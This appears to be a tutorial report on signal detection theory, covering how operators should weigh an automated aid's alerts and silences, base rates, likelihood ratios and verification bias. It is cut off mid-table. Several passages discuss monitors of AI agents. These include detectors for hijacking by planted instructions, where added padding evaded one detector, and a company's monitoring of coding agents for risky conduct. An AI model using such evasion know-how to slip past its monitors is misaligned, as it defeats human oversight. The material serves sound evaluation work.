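# How an operator's decision threshold should change after an AI alert and after its silence

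## The decision an operator faces beside an automated alarm

Many jobs consist of watching for something rare, such as a tumour on a scan, an intruder on a network or a faulty part on a production line. The person watching often has help from a classifier, a program that examines each case and either raises an alert or stays silent. The person still makes the final decision, and has to weigh the program's output against what they see themselves. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account from the 1940s of decisions based on noisy evidence, can be used to work out how much weight to give that output.

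In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) gave 60 students a simulated factory job. On each trial, a rectangle on a screen represented an item, and the student had to judge from its height whether the item was intact or defective. Defective items were taller on average, but the two ranges overlapped, so an item of middling height could be either. A classification system also judged each item, sometimes wrongly, and a small square above the rectangle turned red for "defective" or green for "intact". A student might therefore lean slightly towards "intact" but see a red light.

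In the vocabulary of the theory, the defect is the *signal* and its absence is *noise*. The student is the *operator* and the classification system is the *aid*. A green light is a form of *silence*: the aid has examined the item and raised no alert, which is evidence in its own right. Each decision ends in one of four ways, and Douer and Meyer attached points to each:

| | Operator declares a defect | Operator passes the item |
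|---|---|---|
| Item is defective | Hit: +1 | Miss: −2 |
| Item is intact | False alarm: −1 | Correct rejection: +1 |

Two rates summarise an operator's record. The hit rate is the share of signals the operator catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of noise cases the operator calls signals.

### Evidence, sensitivity and the cutoff

The theory treats the operator's impression of an item as a single number, higher when the item looks more like a signal. In the simplest version, these numbers follow two bell curves of equal width, one for noise and one further to the right for signals. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is the operator's *sensitivity*, d′. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the operator can only guess.

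Because the curves overlap, the operator needs a *cutoff*, c, above which they declare a signal. Suppose that d′ = 1 and the cutoff sits exactly halfway between the peaks. Then 69% of the signal curve and 31% of the noise curve lie above it, so the operator catches 69% of the defects and wrongly condemns 31% of the intact items. Moving the cutoff raises or lowers both figures together:

| Cutoff c (from the midpoint) | Criterion β | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
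|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.61 | 84% | 50% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 69% | 31% |
| +0.5 | 1.65 | 50% | 16% |

The second column gives the same threshold as the *criterion*, β, which is the height of the signal curve divided by the height of the noise curve at the cutoff. This likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an impression of that strength is when a signal is present than when it is absent. The curves cross at the midpoint, so β is 1 there. Elsewhere, the relation ln β = c × d′ converts one measure into the other. Meyer and Kuchar (2020) use this relation throughout their analysis in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*.

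An observer can recover both sensitivity and cutoff from a record of decisions. If z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The second formula needs its plus sign because a minus would make c a restatement of d′. Bartlett and McCarley (2017) print a minus when they introduce c in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, but their later formulas have the correct sign. In a short test, an operator may catch every signal, which gives a hit rate of 1 and an infinite z. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies these formulas to people checking AI-assisted work, uses the standard correction of adding one half to each count, so the hit rate becomes (hits + 0.5) / (signals + 1).

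Accuracy is a poor substitute for these two measures because it mixes them. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, compares two people who take a memory test on faces. One recognises 84% of the faces seen earlier and mistakenly identifies 16% of the new ones as seen before. For the other, these rates are 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of about 2, but the second person's cutoff is about one standard deviation lower. Their accuracy is therefore 74%, compared with 84% for the first person, which makes their memory look worse.

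Where the cutoff ought to go depends on two things besides the evidence. One is the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are signals. The other is the set of payoffs. For an operator working alone, the criterion that earns the most on average is

β = (1 − p) / p × (value of a correct rejection − value of a false alarm) / (value of a hit − value of a miss)

where p is the base rate. The first fraction is the odds against a signal. The second compares what is at stake in a noise case with what is at stake in a signal case. In the factory task 40% of the items were defective, so the odds were 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and the payoffs gave (1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 2/3. The product is 1, which means that a student without an aid did best with the cutoff at the midpoint.

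The best cutoff is very different when defects are rare. If only 4% of the items were defective and the payoffs stayed the same, β would be 16. An operator with d′ = 1 would then have to set the cutoff so high that they caught only about 1% of the defects. So an operator of modest skill who watches for rare signals can do little good alone unless a miss is far worse than a false alarm. Any outside information that separates suspicious cases from ordinary ones would help such an operator a lot.

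### What an alert and a silence should do to the cutoff

An aid supplies that information. The weaker of the two aids in Douer and Meyer's experiment had a d′ of 1, with the same hit rate (69%) and false-alarm rate (31%) as the operator in the table above. Of the items it marked red, 60% were defective, compared with 23% of those it marked green. The operator is in effect inspecting two batches with different base rates, and a single cutoff cannot suit both.

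**The operator should therefore lower their cutoff after an informative alert and raise it after an informative silence.** This is called the *contingent criterion rule*. How far the cutoff should move depends on the aid's hit and false-alarm rates. If the aid's red light is equally common for good and bad items, the cutoff should be the same after an alert as after silence. If the aid is perfect, the operator should ignore their own evidence.

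Meyer and Kuchar work through a case between these extremes, in which the operator and the aid each have a d′ of 1 and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. The operator's best cutoff is −0.693 without the aid, −1.321 after an alert and 0.313 after silence. If an item leaves an impression of −1, an unaided operator should pass it, but an operator with the same impression who has just seen an alert should declare a signal. If the impression is 0, an unaided operator should declare a signal, but an operator should pass the item after silence.

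An item at −1.5 falls below all three cutoffs, so the operator should pass it even after an alert. The rule therefore differs from *deference*, in which an operator adopts the aid's answer in some share of cases, no matter how strong their own evidence is.

In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading, and its chief executive resigned. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its internal risk systems. Douer and Meyer (2023) open *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* with this case and ask whether people should always have to resign after ignoring a warning that proves correct. Their worked example, which is not a model of the bank, suggests not. Signals make up 20% of cases, and an alert alone raises the probability of a signal to 72%. But the operator has also seen strong evidence of noise, which,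 combined with the alert, puts the probability at 8%. Given the payoffs in the example, declaring a signal would lose 8.4 points on average, whereas passing the case would gain 7.6. Overriding the alert is therefore the right decision, even though the case turns out to be a signal.

### Which way the words point

Writers on this subject use the same terms in opposite senses. In this report, a *lower* cutoff always means that the operator is more willing to declare a signal. Negative values of c, which psychologists call "liberal", indicate a bias toward declaring a signal, and positive values are called "conservative". "Raising acceptance" means becoming more willing to accept that a signal is present.

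In the factory experiment, though, the button marked "Accept" was for intact items, so a student who pressed it more often had a higher cutoff. Douer and Meyer's 2023 paper uses the terms the opposite way, with "accept" for signals and "reject" for noise. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of large language models that audit recommendations, follows the factory usage, where ACCEPT means that the recommendation is sound and REJECT means that something is wrong with it. In that study, a more negative c means a stronger tendency to reject, which fits the usual sign convention because the signal is a flaw.

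The term "lenient" can also mislead. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes over-reliance on AI output as a criterion that is too lenient, meaning lenient towards the work being inspected. Someone with this criterion lets errors through, so their cutoff on the evidence scale is too high, and Bartlett and McCarley would call it conservative. The safest way to read an unfamiliar study is to find out first which response counts as a hit, then interpret the other terms accordingly.

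### Compliance and reliance

An operator can use alerts well and silences poorly, or the other way round, and a single score for "trust in the aid" would hide the difference. *Compliance* is acting on alerts, and *reliance* is treating silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. Compliance shows up as a lower decision threshold after an alert, and reliance as a higher one after silence. Joachim Meyer proposed the distinction in 2001, in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, after an experiment in which students judged a visual stimulus with the help of a warning indicator. A later paper by Meyer, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, built a general analysis of warning systems around the distinction.

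The aid's false alarms weaken the case for complying with its alerts, and its misses separately weaken the case for relying on its silence. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, tested this with student pilots who kept a cursor on a target while watching a traffic display for aircraft on course to pass too close. In the first experiment, the alert missed 10 of 46 conflicts and sounded for 10 of 34 harmless aircraft. In the second, it had a lower threshold and missed only 4 conflicts but sounded for 16 harmless aircraft. With the second alert, the pilots complied less but kept the cursor on target better. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers can be justified in accepting more false alarms to avoid misses, although they were comparing results from two separate experiments.

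Their study also points to a second meaning of reliance, which is skipping the inspection itself. In the factory task, the students had a rectangle in front of them whatever the colour of the light. A pilot who relies on a silent alert may not look at the traffic display at all, and then has no evidence of their own to compare with any cutoff. The contingent criterion rule describes how to judge a case after inspecting it. How much inspection a silent aid should save depends on what else the operator has to do.

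### Where the idea came from

In 1964, Irwin Pollack and A. B. Madans published the first study of how well a combination of detectors can perform. Bartlett and McCarley describe two simple rules from that study. The first has the team declare a signal if either member does, and the second only if both do. If two detectors each have a 69% hit rate and a 31% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent, the first rule gives 90% hits and 52% false alarms, and the second gives 48% and 10%. Both rules ignore how strong the operator's impression is, so a glaring defect counts for no more than a marginal one.

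G. A. Murrell's 1977 experiment came closer to the operator's situation. Participants searched 16 lines, in four groups of four, for a longer segment, sometimes with a visual cue. Some cues indicated only that a long segment might be present, and others pointed to a particular group. According to Meyer and Kuchar, participants used different cutoffs after positive and negative cues, but they benefited only when the cue gave a location. Meyer and Kuchar also cite Murrell for the point that the proper gap between the two cutoffs depends only on the aid's accuracy, not on the operator's skill or the payoffs.

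Two 1985 works gave the subject its present form. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, considered automated factories, airliner flight decks and power plant control rooms, where a machine tracks a process and a human monitor examines the data when the machine raises an alert. They modelled the machine and the human as a single detection system whose members receive partly correlated information. Their main result, a warning to designers, was that the alert threshold that makes the machine most accurate by itself is not the one that makes the pair most accurate.

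In the same year D. E. Robinson and Sorkin set out the contingent criterion model, in which the operator sees the aid's judgment first and then evaluates their own evidence against a criterion that depends on it. Bartlett and McCarley describe this as the most common account of how people work with aids that give yes-or-no answers. The model serves as both a standard for what operators should do and a hypothesis about what they actually do, but the evidence for the hypothesis is weaker. Operators' measured criteria move in the predicted direction, though usually not far enough. But Bartlett and McCarley point out that any strategy that makes people tend to agree with the aid will produce the same pattern. For example, an operator who settled every disagreement with the aid by tossing a coin would also appear to have a lower criterion after alerts than after silences.

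## Measuring what an alert and a silence are worth

The first step in setting the operator's two cutoffs is to measure the aid's hit rate H, its false-alarm rate F and the base rate p. All three should describe the cases the operator will see, which may differ from those the developer tested the aid on.

Bayes' rule combines them into two *posterior probabilities*, one for each output of the aid:

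P(signal | alert) = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

P(signal | silence) = p(1 − H) / [p(1 − H) + (1 − p)(1 − F)]

Suppose that 1% of cases are signals and that the aid has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. These values serve as a running example from here on. Among 10,000 cases, the average result is:

| | Signal | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Silence | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
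| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The probability of a signal is 90/585, or 15.4%, after an alert and 10/9,415, or 0.11%, after silence. Medical writers call the first figure the positive predictive value, and machine-learning researchers call it precision. The negative predictive value is the share of silences that are correct, here 99.89%.

Likelihood ratios give the same answer. An alert is 90/5 = 18 times as probable when a signal is present as when it is absent. For silence, the ratio is 10/95, or about 0.105. Multiplying the odds before the aid's output by the likelihood ratio gives the odds afterwards. Here the starting odds are 1 to 99, so an alert raises them to 18 to 99, which is a probability of 18/(18 + 99), or 15.4% as before. The ratios do not depend on the base rate, so they still hold if signals become more or less common while the aid works as before. The operator also needs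 them to calculate the two criteria.

### When an alert is evidence of a signal

An alert raises the probability of a signal, and silence lowers it, exactly when H is greater than F, because that is when H/F is above 1 and (1 − H)/(1 − F) is below 1. Douer and Meyer express this as an ordering in which the base rate lies between the two posteriors. It must lie there because it is their average, weighted by how often each output occurs. In the running example, 5.85% of cases produce an alert and 94.15% do not, so the weighted average is 0.0585 × 15.4% + 0.9415 × 0.11%, which comes to 1%.

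If H is lower than F, an alert is evidence of noise. This can happen even with a detector that works well in testing. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied programs that search the records of AI agents for sessions in which an attacker took control by planting instructions in material the agent read. One program, a logistic regression, caught 77% of hijacked sessions and falsely flagged 19% of the others. Adding 1,200 characters of padding to the planted text cut its hit rate to 3%. The harmless sessions were unchanged, so the false-alarm rate stayed at 19%, and an alert became about six times more likely for a harmless session than for a hijacked one. The researchers did not test whether the padded instructions would still have hijacked the agent.

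### Why one reliability figure is not enough

Manufacturers and researchers often describe an aid by the percentage of cases it gets right. The two cockpit alerts in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments show what this leaves out. Each was right about 60 of 80 aircraft, which makes both "75% reliable", but their outputs are not worth the same:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of alert | Likelihood ratio of silence |
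|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 78% | 29% | 2.7 | 0.31 |
| Lower threshold | 91% | 47% | 1.9 | 0.16 |

With the lower threshold, an alert is weaker evidence of a conflict, but silence is much stronger evidence of safety. A pilot who knew only the 75% figure could not tell the two thresholds apart.

The same method works for aids with more than two outputs. Wickens and Colcombe also tried a version with a middle level, which announced "traffic" for near misses and near conflicts. In the first experiment, this middle alert occurred for 10 of 47 conflicts and 11 of 36 harmless aircraft. Its likelihood ratio was therefore about 0.7, so a pilot had slightly less reason to expect a conflict after hearing it than before.

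Overall accuracy is even less useful when signals are rare. The aid in the running example is right in 94.95% of cases, but a broken aid that never raised an alert would be right in 99%.

Many evaluations instead report the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen signal a higher score than a randomly chosen noise case. The AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but the operator receives alerts at only one. The logistic regression that Abbasi and colleagues tested has an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were hijacked, only 7.6% of its alerts at its threshold would be correct, with about 12 false alerts for every true one. A neural network that read the sequence of the agent's actions had an AUROC of 0.936, and 24% of its alerts would be correct at the same hijacking rate. Their hit and false-alarm rates give an alert a likelihood ratio of about 4 for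 the regression and 15 for the network. The network's silence is slightly weaker evidence that a session has not been hijacked, with a likelihood ratio of 0.33 compared with the regression's 0.28, because the network misses more attacks at its threshold.

### What a low base rate does

Keeping the aid from the running example and changing only the base rate gives very different posteriors:

| Base rate | Probability of a signal after an alert | Probability of a signal after silence |
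|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 15.4% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 66.7% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 94.7% | 9.5% |

A developer who tested this aid on equal numbers of signals and noise cases could truthfully report that 95% of its alerts were correct, but an operator working at a 1% base rate would find that 85% were false. Test sets with a high share of signals are common. In the eleven evaluations of agent monitors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied the share. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) describes a related gap in the major validation studies of tools that predict violence by people awaiting trial. These studies typically report a ranking measure but rarely the predictive value of a "high-risk" flag.

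In computer security, the problem is known as the base-rate fallacy, after work by Stefan Axelsson. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, cites measurements from one large organisation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to true attacks.

Reducing false alarms is usually the only way to make alerts on rare events much more credible. Since the hit rate cannot exceed 100%, the likelihood ratio of an alert cannot exceed 1/F. In the running example, catching every signal would raise the probability of a signal after an alert only from 15.4% to 16.8%. For half of the alerts to be correct at the original hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.9%. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives an example from detecting AI-generated images. At a base rate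 of 1%, 57% of a single detector's alerts would be correct, compared with 13% for a detector ensemble whose false-alarm rate was 9.4 times higher.

The value of silence depends mainly on the hit rate. Raising the hit rate from 90% to 99% would cut the probability of a signal after silence from 0.11% to 0.01% but hardly change the value of an alert.

### Measuring on the right cases

The false-alarm rate depends on the mix of harmless sessions. The logistic regression in Abbasi and colleagues' study flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, 12% of its alerts would be correct if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 4% if all were hard negatives. A published false-alarm rate is therefore of little use without a description of the harmless sessions used to measure it, and an operator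 whose harmless cases are unusually confusing should expect a higher rate than the published one.

The hit rate, false-alarm rate and base rate must also refer to the same unit, which should be the unit on which the operator decides. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a probe that checks each call made by an AI agent for information leaks, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless calls. That percentage describes the workload of a reviewer who looks at one call at a time. But if a single flag halts the whole episode, which consists of many calls, the relevant figure is the share of episodes with at least one flag, which was 59%. Calculating this share from the per-call rate as if flags were independent would give 69%, which is too high because flags cluster in the same episodes.

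### Signals that nobody finds

The hit rate is usually the hardest of the three numbers to measure. Organisations routinely investigate alerts but seldom investigate cases where the aid stayed silent, so they see its false alarms but not its misses.

Suppose in the running example the organisation checks every alert and finds the 90 signals among them. Nobody checks the silent cases, but 2 of the 10 missed signals are discovered in some other way. The records then contain 92 signals, of which the aid caught 90, so its hit rate appears to be 98%. The probability of a signal after silence appears to be 2/9,415, or 0.02%, which is a fifth of the true figure. An operator who trusted these records would set too high a cutoff after silence and would miss signals that their own evidence could have revealed.

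A monitoring system at OpenAI reviews the sessions of the company's internal coding agents after they end and sends suspicious ones to people. According to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, the system flagged every case that employees had separately reported. This is encouraging, but it gives the hit rate only for misbehaviour that employees noticed. Misbehaviour that is hard for people to notice may also be hard for the monitor to detect.

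Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with a hypothetical screening programme for cancer:

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

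Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan seems to catch 50 of 55 cancers, a hit rate of 91%. The last column applies a correction by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes, which assumes that the biopsied patients in each row are typical of that row. Since 5 of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, about 50 of all 400 patients with normal scans probably did. The corrected hit rate is 67/117, or 57%. The false-alarm rate falls from 42% to 9%, because most of the healthy people with normal scans had no biopsy and were left out of the first calculation.

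The correction fails if something besides the scan influenced who had a biopsy. For example, doctors might have biopsied the patients with normal scans who had worrying symptoms. If the other influence was a second or third test, *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes an extension of the method that accounts for all the test results.

Even when its assumption holds, the correction can be very imprecise. In the screening example, the estimate depends on the five patients whose biopsies found cancer after a normal scan. If there had been one such patient, the corrected hit rate would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a real study of a test for cervical cancer that found no missed cases and reported a corrected hit rate of 100%. A single missed case would have reduced it to 70%. They also simulated screening studies of 5,000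 people in which a tenth received the definitive test. The corrected AUROC was right on average, at about 0.75, but 95% of the results fell between 0.58 and 0.86. A study of 100 people who all received the definitive test would have been about as precise.

A subtler error is to check alerts and silences by different methods. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate look better than they are. In one study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had an angiogram, the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether evidence of an embolism appeared later. Checking only briefly when the aid was silent has the same weakness, because a brief check may miss the same signal the aid missed.

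### How many silent cases to check

Cronin and Vickers suggest planning for the problem by giving the definitive test to a random sample of people who screened negative. For an operator's aid, this means drawing silent cases at random and investigating each as thoroughly as an alert, ideally without telling the investigator the aid's output.

If the sample contains no missed signals, the *rule of three* gives an upper limit on the risk. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After more than 30 cases without the event, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n, where n is the number of cases. This is because, if the true risk is r, the chance of seeing no events in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n × r is about 3.

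Bounding the risk after silence at 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 checked cases with no misses. A smaller sample with no misses can still leave the hit rate very uncertain. After 300 such checks, the upper bound on the risk is 1%, which would allow 94 missed signals among the 9,415 silences in the running example. With 90 signals caught, the hit rate could be as low as 49%.

The true risk after silence in the example is slightly above 0.1%, so 3,000 checks would find about three misses on average and none only 4% of the time. The rule of three applies only when the checks find no misses. For three misses in 3,000, an exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.26%. The rule also has to be applied separately to each subgroup, using the number of cases checked in that subgroup. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug regulation,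 where analysts apply it separately to patients of different ages and sexes. If 300 of the 3,000 checked cases came from one factory, with no misses among them, the limit for that factory is 1%.

An upper limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using a 95% limit to be conservative may backfire when the limit is used in a later decision. An operator who treated the 0.1% limit from 3,000 clean checks as the actual risk would set the cutoff after silence too low and raise needless false alarms. A Bayesian estimate that starts with all risks equally likely gives 0.033%. The Jeffreys prior, another common starting assumption, gives half that, so the paper recommends using what is already known about the risk and keeping the full range of uncertainty in the calculation.

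Checking thousands of silent cases takes a lot of work, but many aids produce a score that can help choose which cases to check. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divide the cases into groups, sample more heavily within each group where an error is more likely, judging by the score, and then weight each result to correct for the uneven sampling. On a company dataset in which the classifier was wrong in 0.44% of cases, 500 checks chosen this way estimated the error rate with about a sixth of the mean squared error of a random sample. The gain depends on the score, and on a breast cancer dataset, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, though sampling by score within groups did better.

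An organisation can use the same approach on silent cases alone. Suppose 415 of the 9,415 silences had scores just below the alert threshold. The organisation could check all of these and a random 900 of the remaining 9,000, counting each miss among the 900 as ten. If it found seven misses near the threshold and none elsewhere, its best guess might be close to the truth. But by the rule of three, the upper limit on the risk among the low-scoring cases would still be 0.33%, or about 30 more missed signals. Directed sampling does little to rule out signals that the aid cannot detect, because those signals receive low scores.

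### When the numbers go out of date

A change in the base rate is easy to deal with once someone notices it. The likelihood ratios stay the same, and only the starting odds need to change. If the hit and false-alarm rates are stable, the share of cases that draw an alert gives the new base rate:

p = (alert share − F) / (H − F)

In the running example, a rise in the alert share from 5.85% to 6.7% could mean either that the base rate had doubled to 2% or that the false-alarm rate had risen from 5% to 5.9%. Checking the alerts can tell these explanations apart, since 27% would be correct in the first case and 13% in the second.

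Changes in the aid's accuracy can be much larger than this. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of the agents' tools from their detectors to imitate a workplace where every tool is new, the neural network's false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. Even with a perfect hit rate, the likelihood ratio of its alerts would then be at most 1.4, compared with 15 before. Moving the aid's threshold until it raises as many alerts as it used to may not restore its accuracy, so a steady number of alerts does not prove that the aid still works. Abbasi and colleagues tried this adjustment on an unfamiliar type of work, using 200 sessions without their true status. The regression's false-alarm rate fell to between 22% and 31%, but the network caught only 12% to 27% of the attacks at a 2% attack rate.

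Monitoring the aid's inputs for changes is not enough either. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) reports a test period in which higher scores from a forecasting model went with lower risk. A monitor comparing the inputs with earlier ones raised no warning, but a check against the true outcomes revealed the reversal. Someone has to keep checking a sample of recent alerts and silences for as long as the aid is in use.

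### An aid that is better at some signals than others

A hit rate of 90% may be an average over very different kinds of signal. Suppose 80 of the 100 signals in the running example are familiar attacks and 20 are new ones, and the aid catches 78 of the familiar attacks and 12 of the new ones. Silence then reduces the probability of a familiar attack from 0.8% to 0.02%, but that of a new attack only from 0.2% to 0.08%. New attacks make up a fifth of all signals but four fifths of the ones the aid misses. An operator inspecting a case after silence should therefore look mainly for new attacks, and should discount evidence of one much less than equally strong evidence of a familiar attack.

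The average hit rate also changes with the mix of signals. If new attacks made up half of all signals, the overall hit rate would fall to 79% and the risk after silence would double to 0.23%, even with the same aid and base rate. An operator could predict this change from separate hit rates for each kind of signal, but those are harder to estimate. If the aid catches 12 of 20 new attacks, its true hit rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

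## Calculating the two thresholds

The operator's two criteria depend on the likelihood ratios of an alert and a silence, the base rate, and how bad each kind of error is. Converting the criteria to positions on the evidence scale also requires the operator's own sensitivity. In the running example, 1% of cases are signals, and the aid has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Suppose also that the operator has a d′ of 2 and that a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

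### From costs to a criterion

Consider first an operator without an aid, who has inspected a case and puts the probability of a signal at q. Michael Landy, in a handbook chapter also called *Signal Detection Theory*, finds the better response by comparing the average value of each. If a signal is present, declaring one avoids the net cost of a miss, which is the value of a hit minus the value of a miss. If no signal is present, declaring one incurs the net cost of a false alarm, which is the value of a correct rejection minus the value of a false alarm. The operator should therefore declare a signal when

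q × net cost of a miss > (1 − q) × net cost of a false alarm

Rearranging this gives a condition on the odds of a signal:

q / (1 − q) > U, where U = net cost of a false alarm / net cost of a miss

In the running example, U is 1/50, so the operator should declare a signal whenever the odds of one are better than 1 to 50, a probability of just under 2%.

The costs have to be net because a correct decision may cost something too. Suppose every declared signal leads to an investigation costing 1 unit, and an undetected signal does 51 units of damage. A hit still costs 1 unit, so the net cost of a miss is 51 − 1 = 50 units.

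An organisation that cannot say how bad a miss would be may still know how probable a problem must be before it wants someone to act. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives the example of a radiologist who orders further tests when the probability of breast cancer exceeds 5%. The odds at 5% are 1 to 19, so this threshold implies that missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A 2% threshold implies that it is 49 times as bad. In the paper's illustration, the lower threshold catches 15 more of every 100 cancers and raises false alarms for 30 more of every 100 women without cancer.

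The odds of a signal after inspection are the odds beforehand, P/(1 − P), multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the operator's impression. They exceed U when that likelihood ratio exceeds

β = [(1 − P) / P] × U

This is the unaided criterion from the start of the report. Swets and colleagues credit it to 1954 work by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. In the running example, it is 99 × 0.02 = 1.98. The rarity of signals multiplies the criterion by 99 and the severity of a miss divides it by 50, so the two effects largely cancel.

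### Adding the aid's output

An alert or a silence changes the probability of a signal before the operator weighs their own evidence. The costs stay the same, so the posterior probability replaces P and the rest of the formula is unchanged. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) makes this substitution for a person who decides whether to engage targets that an automated weapon system has classified.

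After an alert in the running example, there are 90 signals to 495 noise cases, so the odds against a signal are 5.5 and the criterion is 5.5 × 0.02 = 0.11. After silence, there are 10 signals to 9,405 noise cases, so the odds against a signal are 940.5 and the criterion is 940.5 × 0.02 = 18.81.

There is a shorter route to the same numbers. Since an alert multiplies the odds of a signal by its likelihood ratio, it divides the criterion by that ratio:

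β after an alert = [(1 − P) / P] × U × F / H

β after silence = [(1 − P) / P] × U × (1 − F) / (1 − H)

The threshold is 1.98 / 18 = 0.11 after an alert and 1.98 / (10/95) = 18.81 after silence. After an alert, the operator should declare a signal unless noise is more than about nine times as likely as a signal to produce their own impression. After silence, they should declare a signal only if a signal is at least about 19 times as likely as noise to produce that impression.

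Multiplying the two likelihood ratios assumes that the aid's output is unrelated to the operator's impression among signals alone and among noise cases alone. The next section drops this assumption.

### Why the gap between the criteria stays the same

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

ln β = ln [(1 − P) / P] + ln U − ln (likelihood ratio of the output)

The first two terms are the same after an alert as after silence, so they disappear when one criterion is subtracted from the other. What remains is the correct criterion shift:

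ln β after silence − ln β after an alert = ln [H / (1 − H)] + ln [(1 − F) / F]

The difference between the two log thresholds here is ln 9 + ln 19 = ln 171, or 5.14, so the likelihood ratio the operator needs from their own evidence is 171 times as high after silence as after an alert. This difference does not depend on the base rate, the costs or the operator's skill. Meyer and Kuchar use it as their standard for how much an operator should respond to an aid.

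Changing the base rate or the costs moves both criteria by the same factor:

| | β without the aid | β after an alert | β after silence | Ratio of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1.98 | 0.11 | 18.81 | 171 |
| Base rate of 10% | 0.18 | 0.01 | 1.71 | 171 |
| Miss and false alarm equally costly | 99 | 5.5 | 940.5 | 171 |

An operator can therefore have the right gap between the two criteria and still have both in the wrong place. Suppose an operator trains with the same aid and costs, but on cases of which half are signals. Their best criteria in training would be 0.0011 and 0.19. If they kept these criteria where only 1% of cases are signals, both would be too low by a factor of 99. They would raise far too many false alarms, even though their response to the aid, measured by the gap, would be perfect.

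The shift is the sum of two moves, one after an alert and one after silence, which need not be equal. In the running example, an alert should lower ln β by 2.89 and silence should raise it by 2.25. The two cockpit alerts in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments show how the aid's threshold affects the size of each move. With the higher threshold, an alert should have lowered the pilot's ln β by 0.98 and silence should have raised it by 1.18. With the lower threshold, the figures were 0.66 and 1.81, so the total shift was similar but more of it came from silence.

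The shift does depend on the costs if they differ between alerts and silences. Meyer and Kuchar assume that they do not, but an organisation might punish an employee more severely for missing a signal that the aid had flagged. If the operator's penalty for such a miss were 100 units instead of 50, the best criterion for the operator after an alert would fall from 0.11 to 0.055. If the damage to the organisation were still 50 units, the operator would have a reason to accept alerts that it would be better for the organisation to reject.

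### From criterion to cutoff

As before, c = ln β / d′ for bell curves of equal width. With a d′ of 2, the operator's cutoff should be 0.34 without the aid, −1.10 after an alert and 1.47 after silence. Landy measures the cutoff from the peak of the noise curve instead of the midpoint between the two peaks, which adds d′/2 to each value and gives 1.34, −0.10 and 2.47.

These cutoffs are further apart than one might expect. After an alert, the operator should declare a signal even if the case looks like typical noise (−1, the peak of the noise curve). That impression is about 7.4 times as probable for noise as for a signal, but the alert has raised the probability of a signal to 15.4%. Combining the two gives a probability of 2.4%, which is still above the 2% at which declaring is worthwhile. After silence, the operator should pass even a case that looks like a typical signal (1, the peak of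 the signal curve), because the probability that it is a signal is only 0.8%.

The right criteria are the same for every operator, but a less skilled operator has to move the cutoff further to reach them:

| Operator's d′ | Cutoff without the aid | Cutoff after an alert | Cutoff after silence | False alerts the operator should overrule | Signals missed by the aid that the operator should catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
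| 1 | 0.68 | −2.21 | 2.93 | 4% | 1% |
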